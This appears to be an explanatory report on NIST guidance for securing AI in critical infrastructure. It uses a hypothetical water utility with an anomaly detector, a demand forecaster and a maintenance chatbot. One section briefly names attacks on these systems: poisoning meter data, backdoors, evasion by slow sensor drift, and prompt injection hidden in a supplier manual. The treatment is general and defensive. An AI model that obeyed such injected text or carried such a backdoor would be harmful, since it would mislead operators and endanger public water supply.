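# NIST cybersecurity guidance for AI systems in critical infrastructure

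## What NIST guidance is and which AI systems it has to protect

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement, standards and technology. It publishes guidance on cybersecurity and, since 2023, on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this guidance is relevant to critical infrastructure, meaning services such as energy, water, transport and health whose failure would seriously harm a country. Operators of these services are adding AI to plants that computers already control, and NIST is writing several documents on how to do so safely.

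Congress founded the agency in 1901 because, according to NIST (2009), American measurement lagged behind that of the United Kingdom and Germany and held back industry. *NIST*, a short profile by the engineers' association IEEE, notes that the agency does not regulate industries or enforce standards. NIST therefore does not inspect or fine a water company that ignores its advice.

Who has to follow NIST's security guidance depends on the law behind it, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which makes NIST responsible for security standards and minimum requirements for federal information systems. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), NIST's main guide to industrial computers, states that the Secretary of Commerce can make standards binding on federal agencies, while nongovernmental organisations may use the guide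 voluntarily. A city water department is neither a federal agency nor a nongovernmental organisation, and FISMA does not cover it. NIST also intends its separate guidance on AI risk for voluntary use. A regulator or a contract can still require a particular operator to follow NIST's guidance.

Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026 directed federal bodies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (AI) with "Super Intelligence" (SI), but the technologies covered remain the same for now (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). NIST has since renamed several projects but left its earlier documents unchanged, so both terms are in use. In the rest of this report, "AI" refers to both.

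### Information technology, operational technology and a pump station

Information technology (IT) handles data such as email, customer records and bills. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment. Stouffer and colleagues define OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Their examples include industrial control systems, building automation, transport systems and systems that control entry to buildings.

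A small pump station lifts treated water into a tank on a hill, and gravity carries it down to the houses. A sensor measures the level in the tank, and a programmable logic controller (PLC) checks that level many times a second. A PLC is a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and controls pumps, valves or breakers by fixed rules. In this station, its program may simply start the pump when the level falls below two metres, stop it at five, and stop it immediately if the pressure in the pipe passes a set limit. A network link carries the readings to a control room, where an operator watches them on a display and can change the settings. To change the rules themselves, an engineer uses a workstation that runs the manufacturer's software. The sensor, PLC, display and engineering workstation are all OT, while the computer that calculates each household's bill is IT.

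A PLC failure can make a water tank overflow or run dry, and a loss of pressure can let dirty groundwater seep into the pipes, whereas a billing computer failure only delays the bills. This is why Stouffer and colleagues treat security together with performance, reliability and safety. Restarting a machine to install an update is routine in an office, but in a water system it may require somebody to run the pump by hand. In a survey cited by an industry coalition, only 15% of respondents said that their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

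An attacker who tampers with an OT process can also falsify what its operators see. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion piece, describes a hypothetical intruder who takes over an engineering workstation and changes a controller setting while the operator's display still shows a normal process. In an April 2026 advisory, US agencies reported a similar real case in which Iranian-affiliated attackers reached PLCs through the internet, interfered with the files that hold their programs and altered what operators saw on their screens. The victims suffered disruption and financial losses, but the advisory documented no catastrophic physical failure.

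### A water utility with three AI components

Water is a useful sector for trying out the guidance because its operators have much to protect and often have limited resources. In September 2026, US National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the sector lagged behind others and attributed this to resources, capacity and decentralised management, as MeriTalk reported in *ONCD Plans to Expand Project Watershed 250 to Other Sectors*.

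A hypothetical utility supplies water to a town of 50,000 people from one treatment plant and a dozen pump stations like the one above. It employs a handful of operators and one person who looks after all of its computers. Nobody on the staff builds AI models, but over a few years the utility has acquired three AI components.

Component A is an anomaly detector bought from a vendor. It reads tank levels, pressures, flows and chlorine measurements, compares them with the normal operating patterns the vendor trained it on, and raises an alarm when they deviate. A cannot operate pumps, so it can cause harm only by affecting what people do. Operators may miss a leak or an intrusion if A fails to raise an alarm, and they will learn to ignore A if it raises too many false alarms. The utility has never seen A's training data and receives model updates from the vendor.

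Each night, component B predicts how much water the town will draw in each hour of the next day and sets a pump schedule that fills the tanks while electricity is cheap. The schedule goes straight to the PLCs, so a mistake in B can change how the pumps run without any human decision, although the PLC's fixed rules still apply and will start the pump at two metres whatever the schedule contains. A contractor trained B on the utility's own records of water use, together with weather and calendar data, and retrains it every month. B can also go wrong with no attacker involved. If a brewery opens in the town, for example, the old records no longer describe the new demand. This is called drift, a loss of accuracy that occurs because the process or the data has changed since training.

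Component C, a language-model assistant for maintenance staff, runs on a provider's cloud servers. When a technician asks about a sticking valve, for example, C composes an answer from equipment manuals, old work orders and suppliers' bulletins that the utility has uploaded. C has no connection to the PLCs and produces only advice, but it processes text written by outsiders and stores copies of plant documents on the provider's servers. The provider can also replace the underlying model at any time.

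All three count as AI in federal law. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the same definition, AI systems also use automated analysis to abstract what they perceive into models. A PLC that starts a pump at two metres makes a decision, but it only follows a fixed rule, so it is ordinary OT with the AI components around it.

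*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), NIST's plan for guidance on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, lists examples of AI that operators may use, each with features that would make it more trustworthy. A resembles the plant-monitoring system, which is hardened against hostile input. B resembles the optimisation system, which degrades gracefully in bad conditions and alerts human supervisors. C is a poorer match for its nearest example, a "deterministic" diagnostic assistant that gives traceable reasons with the help of an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and suppliers that make up an AI system. A deterministic system gives the same answer to the same question every time, which a cloud-hosted language model often does not. Some examples go well beyond anything this utility owns, including autonomous vehicles and AI agents that respond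 to cyberattacks on their own.

### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The phrase "AI threat" covers two problems that call for different remedies. An attacker may tamper with the utility's AI components, or may use their own AI tools against the utility, even if it runs no AI itself. The US National Security Agency (NSA) raised both problems in guidance on operational technology (OT), which ExecutiveGov summarised in *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* in October 2026. Building AI into OT gives attackers new points of entry, and attackers also use AI to automate reconnaissance and write exploits faster.

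The utility's components are vulnerable to different kinds of tampering. Someone with access to the meter database could inflate the recorded night-time demand for several months, so that B schedules too much pumping after the contractor retrains it. This is data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Poisoning can also leave a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The utility would struggle to find a backdoor in A, which arrived finished from the vendor. An intruder could also use evasion against A, which means altering the input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong answer, for example by shifting the sensor readings too slowly to set off an alarm. C is vulnerable to prompt injection, text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead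 of its user's or operator's. An attacker could hide such text in a supplier's manual.

The industry coalition's report, as The IT Nerd relays it, cites warnings from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps operators defend themselves, about attackers who aim AI-generated scripts at industrial controllers. These scripts exploit familiar weaknesses, such as outdated software and devices that anyone can reach over the internet. In these attacks, AI makes the attacker faster but doesn't change what the utility has to fix.

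One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the attack would still work if the plant had no AI components. In 2026, attackers hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. According to Greig (2026), *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, much of the affected equipment should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with systems unrelated to operations. None of these faults depends on AI, and ordinary OT security measures address them. NIST has published material on those measures too, including a final guide to secure remote access for water utilities and a post by Tang (2026), *Securing Water and Wastewater Operational Technology Environments*. For a utility with a PLC on the open internet, this work comes before any of the AI-specific guidance.

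The test leaves some cases ambiguous. An intruder who gets in through a default password and falsifies the tank readings feeds the same false numbers to the PLC and A. The attack would succeed even without A, but A's failure to raise an alarm makes it worse because the operators were relying on one. An attacker could also use a language model to write the text they inject into C, which would make the case both an attack on AI and an attack with AI.

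NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project page for its planned guidance on AI and cybersecurity, divides the subject into three parts: the security of AI systems, AI-enabled attacks and AI-enabled defence. Component A belongs under defence when it catches an intruder, but it is also a system that somebody has to secure. NIST also considers accidents. Its report on AI incidents, announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), considers both attacks that target AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. An empty tank after the brewery opens would be a malfunction, though the operators could hardly tell it from poisoning on the first morning.

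### Frameworks, profiles, controls and overlays

NIST's documents range from very broad to very specific, and the name of a document usually indicates where it falls.

A framework is a broad structure of outcomes or activities that an organisation adapts to its own needs. The best-known example, the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, lists cybersecurity outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. NIST added Govern to the original five when it finished version 2.0 in 2024 (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision*, 2026). Each outcome describes a result, such as keeping an inventory of hardware, and the organisation chooses how to achieve it.

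A profile selects and ranks a framework's outcomes for one setting, sector or technology. On December 2, 2026, NIST (2026) announced a revised draft of a CSF 2.0 profile for semiconductor factories. One change from the first draft makes it clearer that the profile is voluntary and non-regulatory, which suggests that some readers had thought it was binding.

A control is a specific safeguard, such as an access rule or an integrity check. NIST keeps its catalogue of controls in Special Publication (SP) 800-53. Control SI-7, for example, calls for tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information. SI here stands for System and Information Integrity; the code predates the renaming order and does not refer to Super Intelligence. At the water utility, the control could mean checking, before anyone installs A's model file, that its digital fingerprint matches the one the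 vendor published.

An overlay is a set of controls chosen and adjusted for one kind of system. Stouffer and colleagues include one for OT, with separate sets of controls for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. OT needs adjustments because some good office security practices are hazardous in a control room. For example, a screen that locks after ten idle minutes could delay an operator who may have only seconds to respond.

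Component A can illustrate how the four fit together. A framework states the general outcome that an organisation manages the risks from its suppliers. A profile for water utilities might make that outcome a high priority, since most of them buy their software. The integrity check is a control that helps achieve the outcome. An overlay for AI systems would specify what the check has to cover when the product is a trained model that the vendor replaces every few months. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the page of a project to write such overlays, proposes five use cases. Components A and B would fall under predictive AI, and C under generative assistants.

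Two NIST frameworks have similar names. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in 2023, is a voluntary framework for making AI systems trustworthy, organised as Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The Risk Management Framework, without "AI", is an older procedure for securing federal information systems of every kind, and is normally what NIST's security publications mean by "RMF" alone. Stouffer and colleagues apply it to OT in seven steps: Prepare, Categorize, Select, Implement, Assess, Authorize and Monitor. "Select" means choosing controls from SP 800-53, and "Authorize" means that a senior official accepts the remaining risk and permits the system to run. The AI RMF has no authorization step. A federal agency that operates a dam would put a product like A through the older procedure and might also consult the AI RMF. The town's utility has no federal duty to use either.

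### The main documents in December 2026

Several of the documents most relevant to AI in infrastructure are unfinished, so the date and status of each one matter. NIST released the AI RMF on January 26, 2023 (*AI Risk Management Framework*), and a profile for generative AI in 2024. It also maintains AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the planned overlays will draw on. NIST's OT guide has a final third revision and a draft fourth, which the agency released for comment in September (*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, 2026). When NIST began the fourth revision, its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) listed CSF 2.0 and Release 5.2.0 of SP 800-53 among the guidance the revision would align with.

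| Document | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | January 2023 | Final; under revision |
| Generative AI profile of the AI RMF (AI 600-1) | July 2024 | Final |
| Critical infrastructure profile of the AI RMF | April 2026 | Concept note |
| AI 100-2, taxonomy of attacks on machine learning | March 2025 | Final |
| CSF 2.0 | February 2024 | Final |
| Cyber AI Profile of the CSF (IR 8596) | December 2025 | Preliminary draft; NIST is reviewing comments |
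| SP 800-53, Release 5.2.0 | August 2025 | Final |
| SP 800-53 control overlays for AI | August 2025 and January 2026 | Concept paper and annotated outline; no public draft |
| SP 800-82 Rev. 3, OT security | September 2023 | Final |
| SP 800-82 Rev. 4, OT security | September 2026 | Initial public draft; comments closed November 30 |

NIST has finished only the general documents. A utility can get final guidance on OT from one and on AI from another, but the profile and overlays meant to combine the two are not yet usable. The critical infrastructure profile is furthest from completion. Its concept note describes aims and includes a request for contributions, but contains nothing for an operator to carry out.

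Drafts can also change, so a utility that writes security terms into its contract for A would do better to cite Revision 3 of the OT guide and treat Revision 4 as a sign of where NIST is heading. Revision 4 covers water and wastewater systems in its introduction to OT sectors, follows the structure of CSF 2.0 and discusses the federal Risk Management Framework in an appendix. The changes to the AI RMF are harder to predict. According to an update notice in the web edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These subjects have little to do with sensors and pumps, so the parts that a water utility needs may well remain, but NIST has not published the new text.

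Operators who want finished advice on AI in operational technology (OT) have to look partly outside NIST. In December 2025, the FBI, the NSA and partner agencies in allied countries published joint guidance for operators who run AI in their OT. The agencies warned that these tools open new paths for attackers, according to ExecutiveGov.

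## Trustworthiness and security in the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) for organisations of every size and sector, so it has no chapter on water, electricity or industrial control. A utility that uses it has to work out what "risk", "safe" and "secure" mean for its own pumps and software.

### Risk and risk tolerance

NIST defines risk as a combined measure of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Suppose component B, the utility's demand forecaster, schedules slightly too much pumping every week, which wastes a little electricity each time. If B also lets a tank run dry once in ten years, the utility may have to tell part of the town to boil its water. The dry tank could easily be the larger risk, even though it happens about 500 times less often.

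NIST does not set an acceptable level of risk. It defines "risk tolerance" as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, and it expects organisations to follow any criteria their sector or regulator already has. Where none exist, organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves. NIST advises organisations to safely stop developing or using an AI system that poses unacceptable risks, such as severe harm that is already occurring, significant harm that is imminent, or catastrophic risk.

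One piece of NIST's advice on priorities could mislead a water utility into examining component C, the maintenance assistant, before B. NIST suggests that a system may need less attention at first if it interacts only with other computers and learns from non-sensitive data, such as measurements of the physical environment. B comes close to this description, since it sends schedules to the PLCs and learns from records of water use and weather, while C answers people's questions. But NIST adds that systems with no human users can still affect safety downstream, and that risks of serious injury or death deserve the most urgent attention. For this utility, those qualifications should outweigh the general advice, because B is the only one of the three components that can run a pump.

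### The characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems: they are valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias kept under control. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others. It also considers a system only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic, so good security cannot make up for inaccurate forecasts.

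All seven characteristics can matter for B. For example, detailed meter data can reveal when a household is away, and a schedule that saves money by letting the pressure drop at the edge of town treats some customers worse than others. When people discuss security, however, they most often confuse the first three characteristics on the list.

Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. A reliable system performs as required, without failing, for a stated period under stated conditions. Accuracy (the closeness of results to the true values) and robustness (the ability to keep up performance in varied circumstances) contribute to both validity and reliability. B is valid if the evidence shows that its forecasts are good enough to schedule pumps in this town, and reliable if they stay good enough through a whole summer.

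A safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions", so somebody has to decide which conditions count. If the contractor tests B only with working sensors, B may be safe under those conditions but dangerous when a sensor breaks.

"Secure and resilient" combines two properties. NIST calls an AI system secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. Confidentiality ordinarily means that only authorised people can read something, integrity that only they can change it, and availability that it works when they need it. NIST calls a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in its environment or use, or if it can keep functioning through them and degrade safely and gracefully when necessary. The common security concerns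 that NIST names are data poisoning, the theft of models or training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered for evasion.

These definitions overlap. NIST describes security as including resilience, along with measures to avoid, protect against, respond to and recover from attacks, yet it defines a secure system only in terms of unauthorised access and use. Resilience and robustness both concern performance when conditions change, and NIST acknowledges that they are related. An evaluator can avoid most of the confusion by separately examining what an unauthorised person could do to the system and how the system behaves when something unexpected happens without an intruder.

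### What Govern, Map, Measure and Manage produce

NIST divides the four functions of the AI RMF into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome, such as an inventory of AI systems. NIST stresses that these are not a checklist, and an organisation may select only some of them. Most users would begin with Map once the Govern outcomes are in place. NIST acknowledges that small organisations may face different challenges from large ones, and a utility with one computer specialist is unlikely to complete all 72 subcategories.

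The table gives the main results that an operator would have at the end of each function, with examples for B.

| Function | What the operator produces | Example for component B |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | An inventory of AI systems, named responsibilities, and plans for supplier failures and for retiring systems | A manager who answers for B, and a plan for a month when the contractor cannot retrain it |
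| Map | A record of the system's purpose, setting, limits, outside suppliers and likely harms; a stated risk tolerance; a first decision on whether to proceed | A note that B's schedules reach the PLCs without human approval |
| Measure | Test results with the data and methods behind them, monitoring records, and a list of risks that nobody can measure | A daily comparison of forecast and actual demand |
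| Manage | A decision on whether to use the system, ranked responses to its risks, a record of the remaining risks, and a way to switch it off | A switch that returns the pumps to a fixed timetable |

Several of these outcomes would change how the utility works. Under Govern, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk, so the general manager, not the computer specialist, would be responsible for decisions about B's risks. Measure includes regular assessment by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, so the contractor who built B should not be the only judge of its forecasts. Under Manage, the utility considers non-AI alternatives. A fixed timetable that fills the tanks every night would probably use more expensive electricity than B does, but it would need no monthly retraining.

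The list of unmeasured risks is useful for component A, the anomaly detector, because the utility cannot easily rule out a backdoor in it. The utility can record that nobody has tested for one, so that the manager who accepts the risk knows the test is missing. NIST warns that a supplier may measure risk differently from its customer and may not disclose its methods.

Only one subcategory in this structure, MEASURE 2.7, mentions security by name, and it says just that the organisation evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience. NIST refers readers to its Cybersecurity Framework and the older Risk Management Framework for further help. But in an appendix to the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST notes that the guidance available before 2023 did not comprehensively cover evasion, the copying of models or other attacks on machine learning. A utility that followed the reference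 in 2023 would have found good advice on passwords and network access, but much less on weaknesses specific to trained models.

### Three ways for component B to fail

The differences between the characteristics become clearer when B has one and lacks another.

Suppose first that B is well secured but drifts. Only the contractor can change the model, only the scheduling server can send instructions to the PLCs, and the utility logs every access. Then the brewery opens and draws large amounts of water before dawn. B was trained on data from years without a brewery, so it forecasts too little demand and schedules too little pumping. The PLC still starts the pump when the tank level falls to two metres, so the town keeps its water, but the pump now runs when electricity is expensive and the tank holds less in reserve for a fire. B's forecasts are no longer valid for their purpose, and NIST calls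 secure but inaccurate systems undesirable.

The Measure function should catch this failure because it includes monitoring the system in operation. A daily comparison of forecast and metered demand would show the gap within days, whereas a review of passwords and access logs would find nothing wrong. The Map function can help earlier if it includes a record that B assumes no large new customers, since the utility will know about the brewery when the brewery applies for a connection. An evaluator could also argue that B lacks resilience, which covers unexpected changes in the environment, but the remedy would be the same.

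Now suppose that B's forecasts have stayed within a few per cent of actual demand for a year, but it saves each night's schedule in a shared folder. Any employee, or anyone who steals an employee's password, can edit the file before the PLCs read it. B is valid and reliable so far, but it lacks integrity and is therefore not secure. Accuracy tests cannot reveal the problem because nobody has yet changed the file.

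The security evaluation in Measure should find the open folder, but NIST ties that evaluation to the risks the organisation identified under Map. If the utility describes B there as a forecasting tool and leaves out the path from the folder to the pumps, the evaluator may inspect the model and never look at the folder. Under Manage, the utility then has to fix the weakness with an ordinary restriction on who can write to the file. The same weakness would exist if an employee typed the schedule by hand.

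In the last case, B is secure and accurate but unsafe when a sensor fails. B uses the tank's water level to calculate how long the pump should run. One evening the level sensor freezes at four metres while the real level falls to two and a half. B correctly forecasts that the morning peak will use three metres of water. It orders enough pumping to add one metre, which would fill the tank to five metres if the reading were correct, but the real level reaches only three and a half. After the morning peak, half a metre is left. The PLC has a fixed rule to start the pump at two metres, but it reads the same frozen sensor, so the rule does not start the pump.

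Measure's safety evaluation should also catch this. Under MEASURE 2.6, the organisation demonstrates that the system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. The contractor could freeze the sensor reading in a simulation and check whether B raises an alarm or keeps issuing schedules. A broken sensor must already be listed under Map as a condition that B will meet for anyone to think of this test. Manage provides the means to disengage B and return to the fixed timetable. Ideally, this fallback would include a second level sensor, since the same false reading could otherwise affect both the timetable and the PLC.

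According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST may divide its incident-response guidance in a similar way, because a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions.

### The concept note for critical infrastructure

NIST proposed a profile of the AI RMF for critical infrastructure in Sheh and Stanley's concept note of April 7, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The profile would point operators to specific risk management practices and help them explain their requirements to developers and suppliers in terms those companies can act on.

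Some of the properties that Sheh and Stanley emphasise are already in the AI RMF. Graceful degradation means that a system loses its functions in stages as conditions worsen. For example, B might switch to last week's average demand when its weather data stop arriving, and alert the operator. Fail-safe operation means that a failure leaves the equipment in a safe state. This state is hard to specify for a water pump, because stopping the pump protects the pipes from high pressure but lets the tank drain, while leaving it on can make the tank overflow. An engineer has to choose the safe state for each station.

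Deterministic behaviour is a newer demand that NIST did not include among the seven characteristics in 2023. Between retrainings, a forecasting model like B will normally give the same schedule for the same data, so the utility can repeat a test and expect the same result. But a deterministic model can still be wrong, and B can produce the same wrong schedule every night after the brewery opens.

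The concept note also calls for adversarial robustness, the ability to work properly despite deliberate attempts to cause errors, at every stage of a system's life. For B, this would cover the contractor's training data, the monthly delivery of a new model, and the readings B receives each night. NIST had already named poisoning and adversarial examples as concerns in 2023, but did not say that infrastructure needed more protection than other sectors.

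Sheh and Stanley also want requirements to reflect operators' old equipment, widely spread assets and limited resources. A pump station several miles away may have a controller much older than the AI that sends it schedules, and nobody on site to notice a mistake. They also promise to encourage visibility and collaboration across the AI supply chain. This could be the most useful part for a utility that builds no models. At present the utility can ask A's vendor where the training data came from, but it has no agreed wording for the request and little power to insist on an answer.

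The note's eight example systems give some idea of the intended range. They include:

- plant monitoring that checks whether conditions have moved outside the range in which somebody verified the model;
- systems that predict and maintain stability by combining learned models with physical laws and explicit rules, and that come with verifiable performance guarantees;
- robots and vehicles with several kinds of sensor, redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers;
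- digital twins, which are computer models of real facilities, that keep important data centres running in an emergency without overloading fragile utilities;
- tools that monitor compliance and risk while a human stays involved in decisions.

A simple check based on physical laws could help B with the frozen sensor. If the pump has run for an hour and the reported level has not moved, either demand matches the pump's output almost exactly or something is broken. The operator would then have a reason to send somebody to look at the tank. A verifiable guarantee would be a much stronger requirement than anything in the AI RMF, where a demonstration can consist of tests. The concept note does not say what form such a guarantee would take.

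### Progress since April 2026

NIST had not published a draft of the profile by early December 2026. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated on September 30, 2026, still listed the concept note under the AI RMF. NIST has invited operators, suppliers and others to join a community of interest, which has a mailing list and a planned chat channel, but the project page by Sheh and Stanley gives no date for a draft.

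The revised AI RMF is also unpublished. NIST describes it as "in progress" in a notice on the web version of its *Executive Summary* (2023). NIST originally expected to formally review the framework, with input from the AI community, no later than 2028. A minor revision would be numbered 1.1 and a major one 2.0.

The White House's instruction to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion could affect one provision that matters to operators. GOVERN 3.2, under which an organisation defines who oversees its AI systems and how people and AI share the work, is part of GOVERN 3, a category about workforce diversity. B would use it to decide whether the night operator may override a schedule. NIST could easily keep the provision under another heading, but a utility that cites GOVERN 3.2 in its own procedures should still write out what the provision means, in case the number or wording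 changes.

### Goals without thresholds

One objection to the AI RMF is that it names goals without setting thresholds or specifying tests. *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*, a publication by the privacy-technology nonprofit OpenMined, argues that the framework also lacks specific guidance for infrastructure operators, leaving AI systems in high-risk environments inadequately tested and managed.

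The framework's text supports the first half of this charge. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment and describes its approach as non-prescriptive. MEASURE 2.5 calls for a demonstration that a system is valid and reliable, but does not say how large an error is too large. Two contractors could deliver forecasters with typical errors of 5% and 25%, and both could document their tests and declare the result acceptable. NIST also acknowledges that where people cannot settle on a risk tolerance, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable.

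OpenMined's claim about the result is harder to establish. A utility might leave B untested because it has only one computer specialist or because no rule requires a test, and more detailed guidance would not remove either cause. OpenMined itself points to the lack of mandatory requirements.

NIST also has a good reason for leaving numbers out of a general framework. A demand forecast that is 10% too high wastes some of the town's electricity, whereas a voltage that is 10% too high can damage customers' equipment. No single limit on error would suit both. Defenders of the framework can reply that such limits belong in a profile, where NIST can consider the equipment and the possible harm.

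Other NIST drafts supply some of the missing methods. One, which was open for comment until October 6, 2026, sets out a four-stage procedure for testing AI systems. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the procedure helps organisations build their own evaluations and is meant as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. In July 2026, NIST also released draft templates for public documentation of AI systems. B's contractor could use the procedure to plan a test and the templates to describe the model, but the utility would still have to choose the pass mark.

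The concept note does not yet supply the detail that the reply depends on. Two of the properties it names are relevant to B's failures. Monitoring for conditions outside a verified range would address the brewery, and fail-safe operation would address the frozen sensor. But the note does not specify how far demand may move before B needs retraining, or how quickly B must react to a bad reading. It is even less specific about the open folder, since it mentions adversarial robustness and cybersecurity guidance only in general terms. Sheh and Stanley promise "practical, actionable, and measurable steps" for people with any level of AI expertise, which would answer much of the objection if the finished profile contains them.

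ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) names energy, water and transportation among the sectors concerned, and Sheh and Stanley intend the profile to serve all critical infrastructure sectors. A profile this broad can describe a good test, but it may have trouble setting numerical limits for systems as different as a railway and a water tank. Limits for water would probably have to come from a further profile, an industry body or the utilities themselves.

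The delay also matters because operators are buying AI now. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), compares the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. It argues that safeguards will become much more expensive to add once AI is part of how infrastructure runs. If that is right, a rough profile today would be more useful than a good one published after the utility has signed a ten-year contract for B.

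The utility can begin without waiting for NIST. Under the AI RMF, any organisation can write one profile of its current practice and another of its target practice, then plan how to close the gap. B's current profile might record that nobody compares its forecasts with actual demand. The target could be a daily comparison, with a return to the fixed timetable whenever the error exceeds 15% on three consecutive days. The 15% would be the utility's own guess at first, and its operators could correct it after a summer of records.

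## From broad outcomes to specific controls

The AI Risk Management Framework leaves most of the detail on security to other NIST publications, such as the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, which lists outcomes, and SP 800-53, which lists controls. NIST is adapting both to AI with a CSF profile that will rank the outcomes and a series of overlays that will adjust the controls. Both projects are unfinished, but the drafts are detailed enough to trace an outcome to something an engineer could install for component A, the water utility's anomaly detector.

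### The draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST released a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, IR 8596, on December 16, 2025, and accepted comments until January 30, 2026. In it, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) assume that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and describe what AI adds to it. They wrote for organisations that build AI, buy it, or only need to defend themselves against attackers who use it. They chose not to define "AI" so that the profile would stay useful as the technology changes, and their examples range from rule-based expert systems to language models.

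The draft has three focus areas, called Secure, Defend and Thwart. Secure is about protecting an organisation's AI systems and the supply chains, data and other systems they rely on. Defend is about using AI for cybersecurity, for example to pick out real threats among thousands of alerts, and the risks of relying on such tools. Thwart is about attackers who use AI. Megas and colleagues expect these attackers to work faster and on a larger scale, to fake audio and video in messages to employees, and to disguise malware from tools that recognise it by its signature.

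Component A falls under both Secure and Defend. Components B and C, the demand forecaster and the maintenance assistant, fall only under Secure because they do no defensive work. Thwart applies to the utility as a whole.

The draft's six tables, one for each CSF function, cover 106 subcategories, which are the framework's most detailed outcomes. Megas and colleagues propose a priority for each subcategory in each focus area:

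- **1, high:** the organisation should typically address the outcome first.
- **2, moderate:** the outcome comes next, after those with priority 1.
- **3, foundational:** the outcome is generally important but may be less urgent.

The numbers rank outcomes by priority, not by how difficult they are to achieve. NIST acknowledges that the ranking is subjective, and an organisation can change it to suit its circumstances. NIST also warns that "foundational", the label for outcomes ranked 3, does not mean low priority. That warning may not help a utility with one computer specialist, who cannot do everything at once and will probably leave those outcomes until last.

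The authors list AI-specific considerations next to each priority. Where they found none, they wrote "Standard cybersecurity practices apply", meaning that the organisation's existing cybersecurity programme is sufficient for AI systems. The phrase appears often and is central to a dispute over how much AI security differs from ordinary cybersecurity.

### Two rows applied to components A and C

ID.AM-02 and ID.AM-03 belong to the asset management category of the Identify function. The table summarises both rows, and the last line gives the SP 800-53 controls listed as references.

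| | ID.AM-02: inventories of software, services and systems | ID.AM-03: maps of authorised network communication and data flows |
|---|---|---|
| General considerations | Existing systems increasingly contain AI, which makes it harder to keep an inventory current | None |
| Secure | Priority 2. Standard practices apply, but embedded AI can be hard to identify, especially in purchased systems | Priority 1. Sort traffic into four groups, and track traffic around model registries and dataset sources |
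| Defend | Priority 2. Include AI models, programming interfaces, keys, agents and data, with their integrations and permissions | Priority 2. Map the paths of training data and of requests to models |
| Thwart | Priority 3. Standard practices apply | Priority 2. Standard practices apply; knowing the network makes abnormal traffic easier to recognise |
| SP 800-53 controls | AC-20, CM-8, PM-5, SA-5, SA-9 | AC-4, CA-3, CA-9, PL-2, PL-8, PM-7 |

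An ordinary inventory entry under ID.AM-02 for an anomaly detection tool would give the product's name, version, vendor and server. Discovering that the tool exists is harder. If the vendor added it in an update to monitoring software that the utility already owned, the inventory might still list only the monitoring software. The utility has to ask each supplier whether its product contains AI, and ask again after major updates.

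The Defend column adds items to A's entry, including the model itself, the interface that supplies its readings, its login keys, and its permissions. An auditor could use this information to check that A can read tank levels but cannot change a programmable logic controller (PLC).

Component C shows a weakness in the layout. C is not a defensive tool, so a reader who follows the columns strictly would use only the Secure column and record C as an ordinary cloud service. But C also has keys and permissions and holds copies of plant documents, and the utility would need a record of all these if somebody stole a technician's password. The utility should therefore use the Defend list for C too, even though the draft puts that list under a different heading.

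ID.AM-03 calls for an up-to-date picture of which computers may communicate and what data they exchange. Under Secure, Megas and colleagues separate external traffic from three kinds of internal traffic: traffic from people, from automated processes such as scheduled jobs, and from AI tools.

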